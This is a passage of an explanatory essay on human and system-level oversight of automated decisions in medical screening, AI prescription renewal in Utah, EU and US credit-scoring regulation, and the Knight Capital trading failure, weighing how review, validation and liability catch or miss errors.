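| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the ratings right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. A licence to read mammograms doesn't show that a radiologist will trust their own reading over the AI's.

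Software can also mislead readers by failing to flag a cancer. In an eye-tracking study, ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. A woman in the MASAI trial whose cancer got a low score faced a similar risk, because she had only one reader, who had the software's support.

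These results don't contradict MASAI, because readers can do better overall with the software even if its rare errors badly mislead them. Suppose 100 women have cancer and the software flags 90 of them. If the flags raise the readers' detection rate from 74% to 85% in those 90 women, they find about ten more cancers. If their detection rate in the other ten women falls from 71% to 39%, they miss about three more. Only the last two percentages come from the eye-tracking study, but the example shows how automation bias can seriously harm some patients in a programme that has improved on average.

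The experiments can't show how large that harm is in practice. In the 2023 study, the suggestions were wrong in 30% of the test cases, far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers. The eye-tracking researchers also deliberately chose a set of cases with many errors. Radiologists might be more careful with real patients, but they might also be less careful after seeing the software read thousands of mammograms correctly instead of ten. MASAI avoids this problem by measuring outcomes in real patients, but its results can't show how often a radiologist changed a correct reading to match the score.

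### Doctors who consult a language model

A radiologist can check a flagged area by looking at it again, but a language model's diagnosis takes more work to check because the doctor has to go through much of the same reasoning. Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose six written cases with or without GPT-4, a model that OpenAI released in 2023. Blinded experts scored the doctors' reasoning, and the median was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

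If a model does better alone than a doctor does with its help, a doctor's review may remove more correct answers than wrong ones, as in the break-even example at the start. But the trial is weak evidence for doing without doctors. The fictional patients' cases came with the important findings already written down, and in a clinic, examining patients and working out what matters is a large part of the work. The doctors used the model as an aid and weren't asked to approve or reject its answers. GPT-4 is also an old model, so the result may not hold for newer ones.

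Another randomised trial tested how incorrect AI advice affects doctors' reasoning. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI literacy. One group saw deliberate, clinically significant errors in the model's suggestions for half its cases, and reasoned less accurately than the group that saw unmodified suggestions. The training evidently didn't stop the errors from affecting the doctors' reasoning. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so we don't know whether the training helped at all.

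Human advice can cause the same problem. Sánchez cites an experiment in which doctors given the same wrong advice did about equally badly whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. A second doctor who sees the first doctor's conclusion could therefore be misled in much the same way.

### Reviewers can lose the skill they need

In colonoscopy, AI draws the doctor's attention to possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors find adenomas in more patients when they use it. In a trial of 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients with the software and in 40.4% without it. In a second trial, of 1,058 patients, the rates were 29.1% with the software and 20.3% without it.

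Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres did without AI, before and after the centres introduced the same kind of software. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before and 22.4% in the three months after.

The obvious explanation is that the doctors had come to rely on the prompts, but the study can't prove this because researchers didn't assign anyone at random and the patients in the later months may have been different. The difference remained after they adjusted for other factors, which makes chance differences between patients less likely to explain it but doesn't rule them out. The three months of data also don't show whether the loss lasts. Sánchez found no other study that measured such a loss directly.

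Even so, the possibility that doctors will lose skill matters for any plan to reduce human review. If doctors check only one case in twenty, they get less practice, and the hospital may not discover how much skill they have lost until the software fails. Baum and Laux describe this dependence in their intensive care example. A hospital could watch for it by having doctors do some cases without the software and tracking their results.

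### A test for eye disease that no doctor reads

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, so people who have it need regular eye checks. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised a test in which software examines photographs of the retina and gives the result itself. The main trial behind the authorisation included 900 people with diabetes. No specialist checked the images at the point of care. The software correctly identified 87.2% of those with the eye disease and 90.7% of those without it, meeting the targets set in advance.

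The software only screens patients, so an eye specialist still has to confirm the disease after a positive result and decide what to do. Suppose 1,000 people take the test and 200 have the disease. At the trial's rates, about 249 would test positive, and 174 of them would have the disease. The specialist would see about a quarter of the patients and could correct the 75 or so false alarms.

About 26 people with the disease would get a negative result, and no specialist would look at their eyes to correct the mistake. Their main protection is a later test, which works only if they come back and the disease progresses slowly enough. Whether this is acceptable depends on what would have happened otherwise. The software may be worse than seeing a good specialist that month, but it is much better than no eye check at all, even though it misses one case in eight.

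The design also raises the question of who is liable for a missed case. Malpractice liability normally depends on whether a doctor departed from the customary standard of care, but here no doctor has read the image. A clinic could still be at fault for taking poor photographs or ignoring a positive result. But the company that built the software decided how it interprets images, and only that company can fix a fault in the process. It makes sense for the company to bear the cost of wrong results, because the patient has no human reader to hold responsible and the clinic can't inspect each decision without defeating the purpose of the test.

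### How Utah's software renews a prescription

On 6 January 2026 Utah announced that it would let Doctronic, a health technology company, use AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) called it the first state-approved programme of its kind in the country. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal law technically don't allow AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

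A patient proves their identity and photographs the label of their current medicine. The software compares the label with Surescripts, a database of dispensed prescriptions, and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. If it determines that a renewal is appropriate, it can authorise another 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new medicine or change a dose. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that the company charged $4 per renewal at launch.

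The list of about 190 medicines excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The software must refer a patient to a doctor in several situations:

- the database shows a more recent prescription with a different dose or schedule;
- the case falls outside clinical guidelines or is too complex;
- the information conflicts, or suggests a complication from the medicine;
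- the patient or the pharmacist asks for a doctor.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the rules for reducing doctors' involvement. The parties signed it in October 2025, although it is titled a draft.

| Phase | Patients | What licensed doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every decision, before a renewal goes to the pharmacy |
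| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The agreement requires doctors to review prescriptions for only 250 patients in all. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, gives the same figure. Spread evenly over 190 medicines, that would be one or two patients for each, far too few to learn whether the software handles any particular drug safely. Becker's Hospital Review, citing Politico, reported instead that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine.

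Phase 2 still protects patients to some extent, because a doctor who finds a mistake can contact the patient. A review within a few days may be soon enough for a drug that does harm slowly, but it may be too late for a blood thinner.

### What the first five months showed

In May, the state published results for the first five months. The software recommended a renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. The reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, about the rest. A second doctor reviewed the disputed cases. In 97% of cases, one doctor or the other found the renewal appropriate, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

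The 91% figure is the better guide because a second doctor reviewed only the cases the first one doubted, so the second opinion could raise the rate of agreement but never lower it. A fair test would also send a second doctor some of the renewals the first one agreed with, since the second might object to a few of them.

Both figures depend on Doctronic's own doctors, who judged the renewals using information the software had collected. Unless they contacted the patient, they couldn't notice a symptom the software had failed to ask about. If they saw its recommendation before forming a view, automation bias may also have increased the agreement. The state has started an independent review, which could help with both problems if the reviewers speak to some patients and judge each renewal before seeing the software's recommendation.

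The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious safety incidents in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update about three months into the pilot. It rated the risk in the disputed cases as minor to moderate at most, based on Doctronic's analyses. An outside team that tried to trick the software found possible weaknesses, but the office considered harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefits yet.

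A doctor approved every renewal, so the absence of incidents is weak evidence of how the software would perform alone. The sample is also small. If 250 patients have no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2% (the usual upper limit, at 95% confidence, is three divided by the number of patients). After 1,250 such patients, the limit falls to about 0.24%, or up to 240 serious errors per 100,000 patients.

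Doctors considered 31% of the software's referrals overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. But Utah wrote in its data sheet, quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, that for a new system "overcaution is appropriate and welcome". If the company does adjust the software to approve more, the results so far will come from a more cautious system than the one patients are using.

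### The medical board's objections

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the pilot. It had learned of the agreement only after the service went live. It argued mainly that a renewal is a medical decision, in which a doctor should reconsider the dose, check for side effects and interactions, and ask whether the medicine still works. Patients who skip this review may stay on an outdated treatment for years.

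The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that several medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch and that doctors were still approving every renewal. The board's members are qualified and independent of Doctronic, but their role is only advisory, so like Ofqual's advisory group they lacked the power to stop a system they thought unsafe. The state has since set up a joint working group with them.

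Much of the disagreement is about what to compare the software with. The board described how a careful doctor renews a prescription. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) says that a doctor covering for a colleague often works through a queue of requests without looking closely at each patient's recent results. Pharmacists in Utah can already give an emergency refill without asking the prescriber. The state's comparison is fairer in principle, because patients who don't get the software will get the usual service. But precise national data on how closely doctors review renewals are limited, as the memorandum acknowledges, so nobody knows how low the usual standard is.

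The memorandum also concedes much of the critics' case. Surescripts shows which medicines a patient collected, but not their blood pressure, kidney function or latest diagnosis. These matter most in chronic illness, which the pilot covers. The state decided not to require access to full health records because around a fifth of Utah adults have no primary care provider and might lose access to the service. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, and record why any patients decline.

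It proposed firmer rules for riskier medicines. Flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, would come off the list. Patients on certain blood thinners would answer questions about bleeding before every renewal, see a doctor after about 90 days and have current laboratory results on file. People taking chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, would have a blood test within 30 days of their first refill. These precautions are sensible, but they seem inconsistent with the claim that the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. They also came four months after launch and followed public criticism from members of the medical and pharmacy boards, which suggests that the state should have consulted the boards earlier.

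### Who answers for a wrong renewal

The agreement preserves an injured patient's right to sue, but the state's licensing division promised not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on renewals that the software authorised, as long as the doctor had no direct contact with the patient. This is fair to the doctor, who may never have seen the case. But the doctor's name on the prescription then protects the patient much less than it normally would, because part of the value of a professional's signature comes from the threat of losing a licence.

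Responsibility therefore has to rest with the company. Doctronic obtained malpractice insurance that holds the AI to the same standard as a doctor, Becker's Hospital Review reported. Yet Doctronic stated in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped claims at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May the state proposed deleting the disclaimer and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar, also found the contract unclear about what Doctronic owes patients injured by its mistakes, according to TechTarget.

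Mello also worried that vendors may expand or change a system after its approval without the same scrutiny. Doctronic already hopes to add medicines, including some injections. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that Utah has meanwhile expanded its experiment to include pilots with the companies Legion, Nolla and August AI, and that two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on. Evidence about renewing a blood pressure pill may not apply to these other uses.

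### Withdrawing review in stages

Under Utah's plan, doctors check every decision while the software is new, so they can prevent harm. As evidence accumulates, they check decisions afterwards, and later only a sample, as system-level oversight takes over. This is better than keeping a doctor in every decision forever or removing them all on the first day. But the plan defines its stages by the number of patients, and it lists the rate of agreement with doctors as a measure but sets no minimum. The state says the software must demonstrate consistent safety before it moves on, and officials do seem cautious, since it was still in phase 1 after about seven months. A pass mark set in advance would make it harder for a company, or a state eager to attract one, to decide later that the results were good enough.

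MASAI set such a mark, the 20% limit on interval cancers. It also had a comparison group and counted cancers, whereas Utah's early results measure how often the software agreed with the company's doctors. Utah could offer the service first to a randomly chosen group of eligible patients, then compare their missed doses and hospital admissions with those of patients not yet offered it. A comparison is needed because patients who choose an online service may do better or worse than average for reasons unrelated to the software.

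Once doctors stop seeing every case, random sampling can be slow to reveal rare, dangerous mistakes. Suppose the software renews 2,000 prescriptions a month and one in 1,000 is dangerous. Doctors who review 5% of the renewals would come across a dangerous one about every ten months, by which time the software would have made about 20. A random sample is good for estimating how often common mistakes occur, but to catch rare and serious ones, reviewers need to concentrate on the riskier medicines and follow up patients who end up in hospital.

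Pharmacists are the one check on individual renewals that remains in every phase. They see that a renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a doctor. They are licensed professionals who don't work for Doctronic, so they are more independent than the doctors on its payroll. But they may know little about the patient beyond the medicines they have dispensed, and a busy pharmacist may assume that somebody else has checked the renewal.

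Clinicians also may not notice when a system performs badly. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone tested it independently. When researchers examined 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors and nurses saw individual cases, like a radiologist reading one head scan at a time, so they couldn't see the overall pattern.

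Somebody also has to repeat the tests when the software changes. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one, on mammograms from women whose cancers were already known. The old version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected, and the new one to 93.5%. There was no real difference for interval cancers. The new version looks better, but it would also change which women get a second reader, and these figures don't come from a randomised trial of that arrangement. A screening programme could bring back double reading for a few months after each major update and compare the results. That requires enough radiologists who still read mammograms regularly, so a programme that cuts its staff by as much as its workload may be unable to do this.

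## Credit scoring and lending decisions

A loan officer who receives a credit score usually gets just a number from another company, which keeps its formula secret. Unlike a radiologist, who can check an AI score against the scan, the officer may have no way to tell if the number is wrong, and the applicant may learn only that the bank has refused the loan.

The main public interest at stake is consumer protection. A wrong decision can stop someone from buying a car they need for work or leave them with debts they can't pay. European law increasingly gives applicants the right to have a person explain or review the decision. American bank supervisors have relied more on independent validation, in which specialists who didn't build a model test how well it works across all applicants.

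### From a score to a refusal

SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. It assigns each person to a group with similar characteristics and assumes they will behave like the rest of the group, according to Mondaq. So a person who has never missed a payment can get a poor score for resembling people who have.

A bank usually combines the credit score with other information about the applicant, such as their income and other loans. Suppose it automatically approves applicants with an estimated 97% chance of repaying, refuses those below 90%, and sends everyone in between to a credit analyst. The analyst can consider a new employment contract for an applicant at 93%, but an applicant at 89% is refused automatically, even if a single outdated entry in the credit agency's file made the difference. A case study by HIIG, an internet research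 institute in Berlin, found human judgement indispensable in ambiguous lending cases. But the bank decides which cases count as ambiguous, and it can save money on analysts by narrowing the range.

The European Parliament's 2020 resolution named banking alongside medicine, law and accounting, probably because a refusal can determine whether someone can buy a home or start a business. The bank holds the licence, and loan officers rarely need one of their own. Supervisors can punish the bank for reckless lending, but a loan officer who approves every refusal without reading it usually doesn't risk losing a professional licence.

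### The SCHUFA judgment

The leading European case began when a lender refused credit to a German consumer, known as OQ, after a negative assessment from the credit agency SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA to explain the score and erase data that OQ considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but it treated the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

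Hesse's data protection authority declined to act against SCHUFA, so OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that the CJEU had never interpreted that article before.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could demand an explanation only from the lender, which generally doesn't know how the credit agency calculated the score. The agency does know, but it wouldn't have to explain the score to OQ because it hadn't made a decision. Companies could then avoid Article 22 by splitting the work between them.

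The judges closed the gap by ruling that the agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which the lender "draws strongly" to grant or refuse a contract. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the agency, and not just the lender, must therefore comply with Article 22.

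The test is hard to apply because it depends on how the lender uses the score. If one bank refuses everyone below a fixed score and another treats the score as a minor factor, the agency makes an automated decision for the first bank but not for the second, although it sends both the same number. The agency would have to ask its clients how they use the score, and they have a reason to play down their reliance on it. Even an honest bank may find this difficult to answer, because a score that contributes 30% of the bank's own rating will make no difference to most applicants but can decide the outcome for anyone close to the threshold.

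The ruling also makes the agency responsible for safeguards it can only partly provide. An employee at SCHUFA can remove a debt that belongs to somebody else, but can't grant the loan or judge whether the applicant's new job makes up for an old default, so applicants still need someone at the bank who is willing to reconsider the decision.

One of Article 22's exceptions covers decisions that national law authorises, and Section 31 of Germany's data protection act contains rules on scoring. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that this section was compatible with EU law. The CJEU sent the case back to that court to decide the question, Michalsons reports. In February 2024 the German government proposed a new section that would have barred agencies from using home addresses and certain other data in scores, but parliament hadn't passed it when early elections ended its term.

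### An explanation the customer can use

The second major ruling concerned a mobile phone operator that refused an Austrian woman a contract costing €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Yet her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), so she couldn't tell from the score alone why the operator had turned her down.

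On 27 February 2025 the judges ruled that she was entitled to an explanation that would let her understand and challenge the decision, as summarised in the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The agency doesn't have to disclose its algorithm, but it must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, according to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*. A complex formula wouldn't be enough, but the agency could tell her how different data would have changed the result, for example that she would have passed without an unpaid bill from 2021. If the agency believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the agency's interests against hers.

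This kind of explanation helps most when the data is wrong. A customer who learns about the unpaid bill can produce a receipt. If the data is right but the formula gives it too much weight, the explanation helps her much less. She may learn that three changes of address counted against her, but she can't check whether people who move often are worse at paying their bills without the records of thousands of customers.

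### A right to human review

The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive makes the lender responsible for review. National rules implementing it apply from 20 November 2026. Under Article 18, if a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess whether a consumer can repay, the consumer can demand human intervention. This includes a clear explanation, a chance to express their view, and a review of both the assessment and the lending decision. When the lender refuses credit after an automated assessment, it must tell the consumer about this right.

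The right to human review applies whenever the assessment involves automated processing, even if a person makes the final decision. A bank therefore can't avoid it by having an employee approve the software's result, and nobody needs to establish how strongly the bank relied on an outside score. The reviewer also works for the organisation that can grant the loan, which the SCHUFA judgment couldn't guarantee.

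Lenders must ensure that their staff have appropriate knowledge and competence, but the reviewer doesn't need a licence and can be a colleague of whoever refused the loan. The directive excludes mortgages, most loans above €100,000 and loans to businesses. An ordinary phone contract paid month by month doesn't count as credit, so the Austrian customer would still have to rely on the GDPR. The AI Act's oversight duties will also cover credit scoring from December 2027.

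A reviewer can easily correct some mistakes, such as a salary with a missing zero. Unfair treatment of a whole group is harder to notice, and the best-known experiment on this gives little reason to expect that lending staff will notice it.

### How lenders and recruiters used AI advice

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reported the Joint Research Centre experiment that the EDPS cited. In the first of three stages, in February 2023, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany played the part of applicants. They spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, a task that stood in for performance at work. They also received a loan of 100 points (€4.30), which grew to 300 points, and could repay as much or as little as they liked. On average they solved 61 sums and repaid 108 points.

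The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. All the models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The "fair" models left out those two characteristics.

That summer, 1,411 professionals, half from banking and half from human resources, each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Bankers earned more when the applicants they chose repaid more, and recruiters earned more when theirs solved more sums. Of the participants, 460 had no AI, 474 saw grades from a fair model, and 477 saw grades from a generic one. The researchers told those with AI which kind of model they had, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

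Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, and they followed neither closely. When a model's recommendation was strongest, they chose the recommended applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They would have earned more by accepting the recommendations.

| Average result | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points repaid to bankers, by the applicants they chose | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
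| Points repaid if bankers had followed the AI | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| Sums solved for recruiters, by the applicants they chose | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Sums solved if recruiters had followed the AI | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

Without AI, the professionals did no better than picking applicants at random. They slightly favoured women, choosing the woman about 54% of the time when a man and a woman were otherwise equal. They also tended to favour applicants from their own country.

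The fair AI removed the preference for women, but it didn't change German participants' bias against Italians. The generic AI moved choices towards men and Germans. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues on the same experiment, reports that the generic AI turned the preference for women into a bias against them. The longer report's detailed analysis finds this reversal among male participants and a weaker effect among female participants. It also finds that the generic AI increased the bias against Italians most among Italian participants, who showed no such bias without it. Both publications show these changes in charts, without exact figures.

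Participants rated the two kinds of AI as about equally fair, even though the researchers had told them that one could lead to discrimination. Those who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely than other participants to have followed its recommendations. Banks that check their human oversight by asking reviewers whether they think for themselves may therefore get unreliable answers.

### What the professionals couldn't do

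The experiment compared similar groups of professionals who saw different advice, so it is good evidence that the generic AI made their choices more discriminatory. It also shows that people can largely ignore a system's recommendations and still absorb some of its bias. The EU Policy Lab (2025), the unit behind the study, concluded that human oversight alone isn't enough to prevent discrimination, and the results support this for the kind of oversight tested.

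But the participants had very little information about the applicants, and couldn't phone them, ask for a bank statement or read a reference. Everything they knew about the applicants, including how closely the applicants resembled them, explained only about 3% of the variation in their choices without AI. A real credit analyst may do better by finding information the software doesn't have, but one with many files to clear and a tight deadline may not look for it.

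The trust game also differs from a loan because these applicants were free to keep all 300 points, whereas borrowers who default usually lack the money or face penalties. The models probably looked more accurate than they would be with new applicants, because they had learned from the same 528 people the professionals were choosing between. The "fair" models were fair only in a narrow sense, since they still used age, which EU law generally forbids employers to hold against applicants.

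The finding that professionals put their employer before fairness comes from interviews with only 13 volunteers. One of them, a German banker, said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." The main experiment tested whether 1,411 professionals followed AI advice, but none of them had an employer to please, because they were choosing applicants for their own reward. When asked afterwards whether picking the best performers or giving everyone a fair chance had mattered more to them, they placed themselves close to the middle. The interviews are still worth taking seriously, since people who admit to putting the bank first are unlikely to be trying to impress the interviewer.

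The study also didn't compare licensed people with unlicensed ones, so lawmakers can't tell from the results whether requiring a licence would help. The professionals interviewed asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI and for feedback on how their decisions turned out.

### Independent model validation

Banks can also look for mistakes without relying on a loan officer to notice them. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, better known as SR 11-7. It set out how American banks should check the statistical models they use. Its main principle was "effective challenge", which means that objective, informed people examine a model critically and get it changed where necessary.

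Effective challenge depends on three things:

- **Incentives:** validators shouldn't have built the model, use it in their work, or have a stake in whether it passes. The bank can also tie their pay to the quality of their reviews.
- **Competence:** they need the technical skill to analyse the model and a good knowledge of the business that uses it.
- **Influence:** they need explicit authority to challenge developers, and managers senior enough to make sure that somebody fixes the problems.

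The right incentives encourage what Sterz and colleagues call "fitting intentions". The AI Act's oversight rules don't require such intentions, so the 2011 guidance was more demanding in this respect.

Validators may be bank employees or outside consultants. Employees are independent of the developers and the lending department, but not of the bank. The bank's internal auditors check whether the whole process works, and government supervisors, who are independent of the bank, can also examine the process. None of these people needs a professional licence. The guidance judged independence by what validators achieved, such as changes the bank made to a model because of their work.

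Validators first examine a credit model's design, including whether the data used to build it resembles the bank's own customers. Once the bank starts using the model, they monitor whether the data going in is still accurate and compare the results with those of other models, such as another agency's scores. They also compare its predictions with what happened. Suppose the model predicts that 300 of 10,000 borrowers will default. If defaults were independent of each other, chance alone would rarely move that number by more than about 35. If 450 people default, the model has probably underestimated the risk, or a recession has hit many borrowers at once.

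The guidance also recognised that relying on a model's users to challenge it is a problem, because they are less likely to question a result that benefits them. A lending manager with a sales target may complain about a model that refuses too many customers, but not about one that approves too many.

### What American regulators changed in 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge and still calls for expertise, sufficient independence and enough standing in the organisation to bring about changes. But it is looser in several ways:

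- It is mainly meant for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, whereas the old guidance applied to all banks in proportion to their size and use of models.
- Banks no longer have to expect a review of every model at least once a year. The frequency depends on the model and its purpose.
- The quality of validation depends on how rigorous it is, not on how the bank organises its risk management.
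- Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for not following the guidance, although they can still act against legal violations or unsafe practices that result from poor model management.

The third change is reasonable in itself, because a separate validation department can still do poor work. But rigour is harder for an inspector to check than organisational structure, so a bank may find it easier to defend a validator who works closely with the developers. The agencies also withdrew a 1997 guide for examiners on credit scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

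The guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some autonomy, because the agencies consider them new and rapidly evolving. Banks must decide for themselves how to control these two types. The guidance still covers traditional statistical models and most other AI models, including a typical machine-learning credit score. KPMG reports that the agencies plan to request information about AI models, including generative and agentic AI. Until they issue something more specific, a bank that replaces its credit model with a language model reading bank statements would be using a model that is harder to test and that the guidance doesn't cover.

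Oversight also covers scores from outside agencies. A bank may never see an agency's formula, but it should still seek to understand how the score works and check it against its own borrowers' repayments. This lets the bank examine a score that its loan officers can't assess in any single case.

### Errors that one check finds and the other misses

Suppose a credit agency confuses people who share a name and date of birth, and this affects one in 5,000 files. Among a million applicants, 200 would have somebody else's debts on their record. That is too few to noticeably change the model's overall accuracy, so a validator could easily miss them. But any of the 200 who asked for an explanation would probably recognise the mistake at once, and a reviewer could correct it by checking an identity document.

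Suppose a software fault makes the bank's system treat missing income figures as zero, so it wrongly refuses 20,000 people. If 2% of them request a review, reviewers may correct 400 decisions and leave the other 19,600 in place. Each reviewer might see only a handful of these cases and treat them as isolated mistakes. A validator who examines how the system handles missing data could find the fault and get it fixed for everyone.

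Comparing a model's predictions with outcomes reveals wrong approvals much more readily than wrong refusals, because banks can see which borrowers default but not which refused applicants would have repaid. One solution is to lend to some applicants the model would normally refuse. If a bank lent €1,000 each to 500 applicants just below its threshold, and only 20 defaulted when the model had predicted 60, the bank would know that it had been turning away good customers. The test would cost at most €20,000 in unpaid loans, and those customers might bring in more than that over time.

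Validators can also approve a model that discriminates. In the Joint Research Centre experiment, the generic lending model was right about 92% of the time and the fair one about 85%, so someone who looked only at accuracy would have chosen the generic model, which favoured men. American guidance gives validators little reason to look further. The 2011 text defined model risk as the potential for adverse consequences, such as financial loss, bad decisions and damage to the bank's reputation. The 2026 text narrows this to adverse financial consequences. Other American laws prohibit discrimination in lending, but a bank has to tell its validators to test for it. A validator who tests only for losses may never compare refusal rates for men and women.

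The two kinds of check work better when the bank connects them. Under the 2011 guidance, banks were supposed to record why staff overrode a model and track whether those overrides turned out well. If 400 reviews all traced a problem to missing income figures, someone reading them together would find the fault without waiting for the next validation. If loans that reviewers approved against the model's recommendation kept performing well, the bank would know the model needed revision. The 2026 text has no passage on overrides, so each bank now has to decide whether to keep recording and tracking them.

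## Algorithmic trading

In algorithmic trading, a computer decides whether to place an order, or sets its timing, price or size, and nobody has time to review each order. Regulators therefore set requirements for the people who build and supervise the software, and make firms limit what it can do. This is system-level oversight, with almost no individual review of the kind a customer can request from a bank after being refused a loan.

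Oversight of algorithmic trading aims to keep markets orderly and fair. A faulty trading program can harm people who have never dealt with the firm that runs it, because anyone trading the same shares at that moment gets a distorted price.

### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, one of its systems malfunctioned for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructs the failure. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

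The system was a router called SMARS, which split customers' orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. Knight was adding new code because the New York Stock Exchange was about to launch a programme for small investors' orders. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

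Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check, and nobody noticed. The setting now started the new code on seven servers, but it started Power Peg on the eighth.

At about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system at Knight began emailing staff about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

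When trading began, the eighth server kept sending child orders after it had filled the customers' original orders. Another part of Knight's system recorded that those orders were complete, but the router didn't receive that information. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it didn't own.

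As soon as the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that held trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where it came from. The technology team tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which started Power Peg on those servers too.

In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%. Some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

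### The limit that couldn't stop anything

Knight was already subject to an SEC rule that required brokers to automatically block orders that would exceed preset financial limits. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions built up, but hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. If the positions grew at a steady pace, the account passed $2 million in about a second.

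Knight Capital relied on people watching a screen that gave no automatic alerts, didn't show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. A better screen would have helped, but even someone who needed only one minute to understand the problem and disconnect the router would have left Knight with almost $150 million in unwanted positions, assuming they built up at a steady rate.

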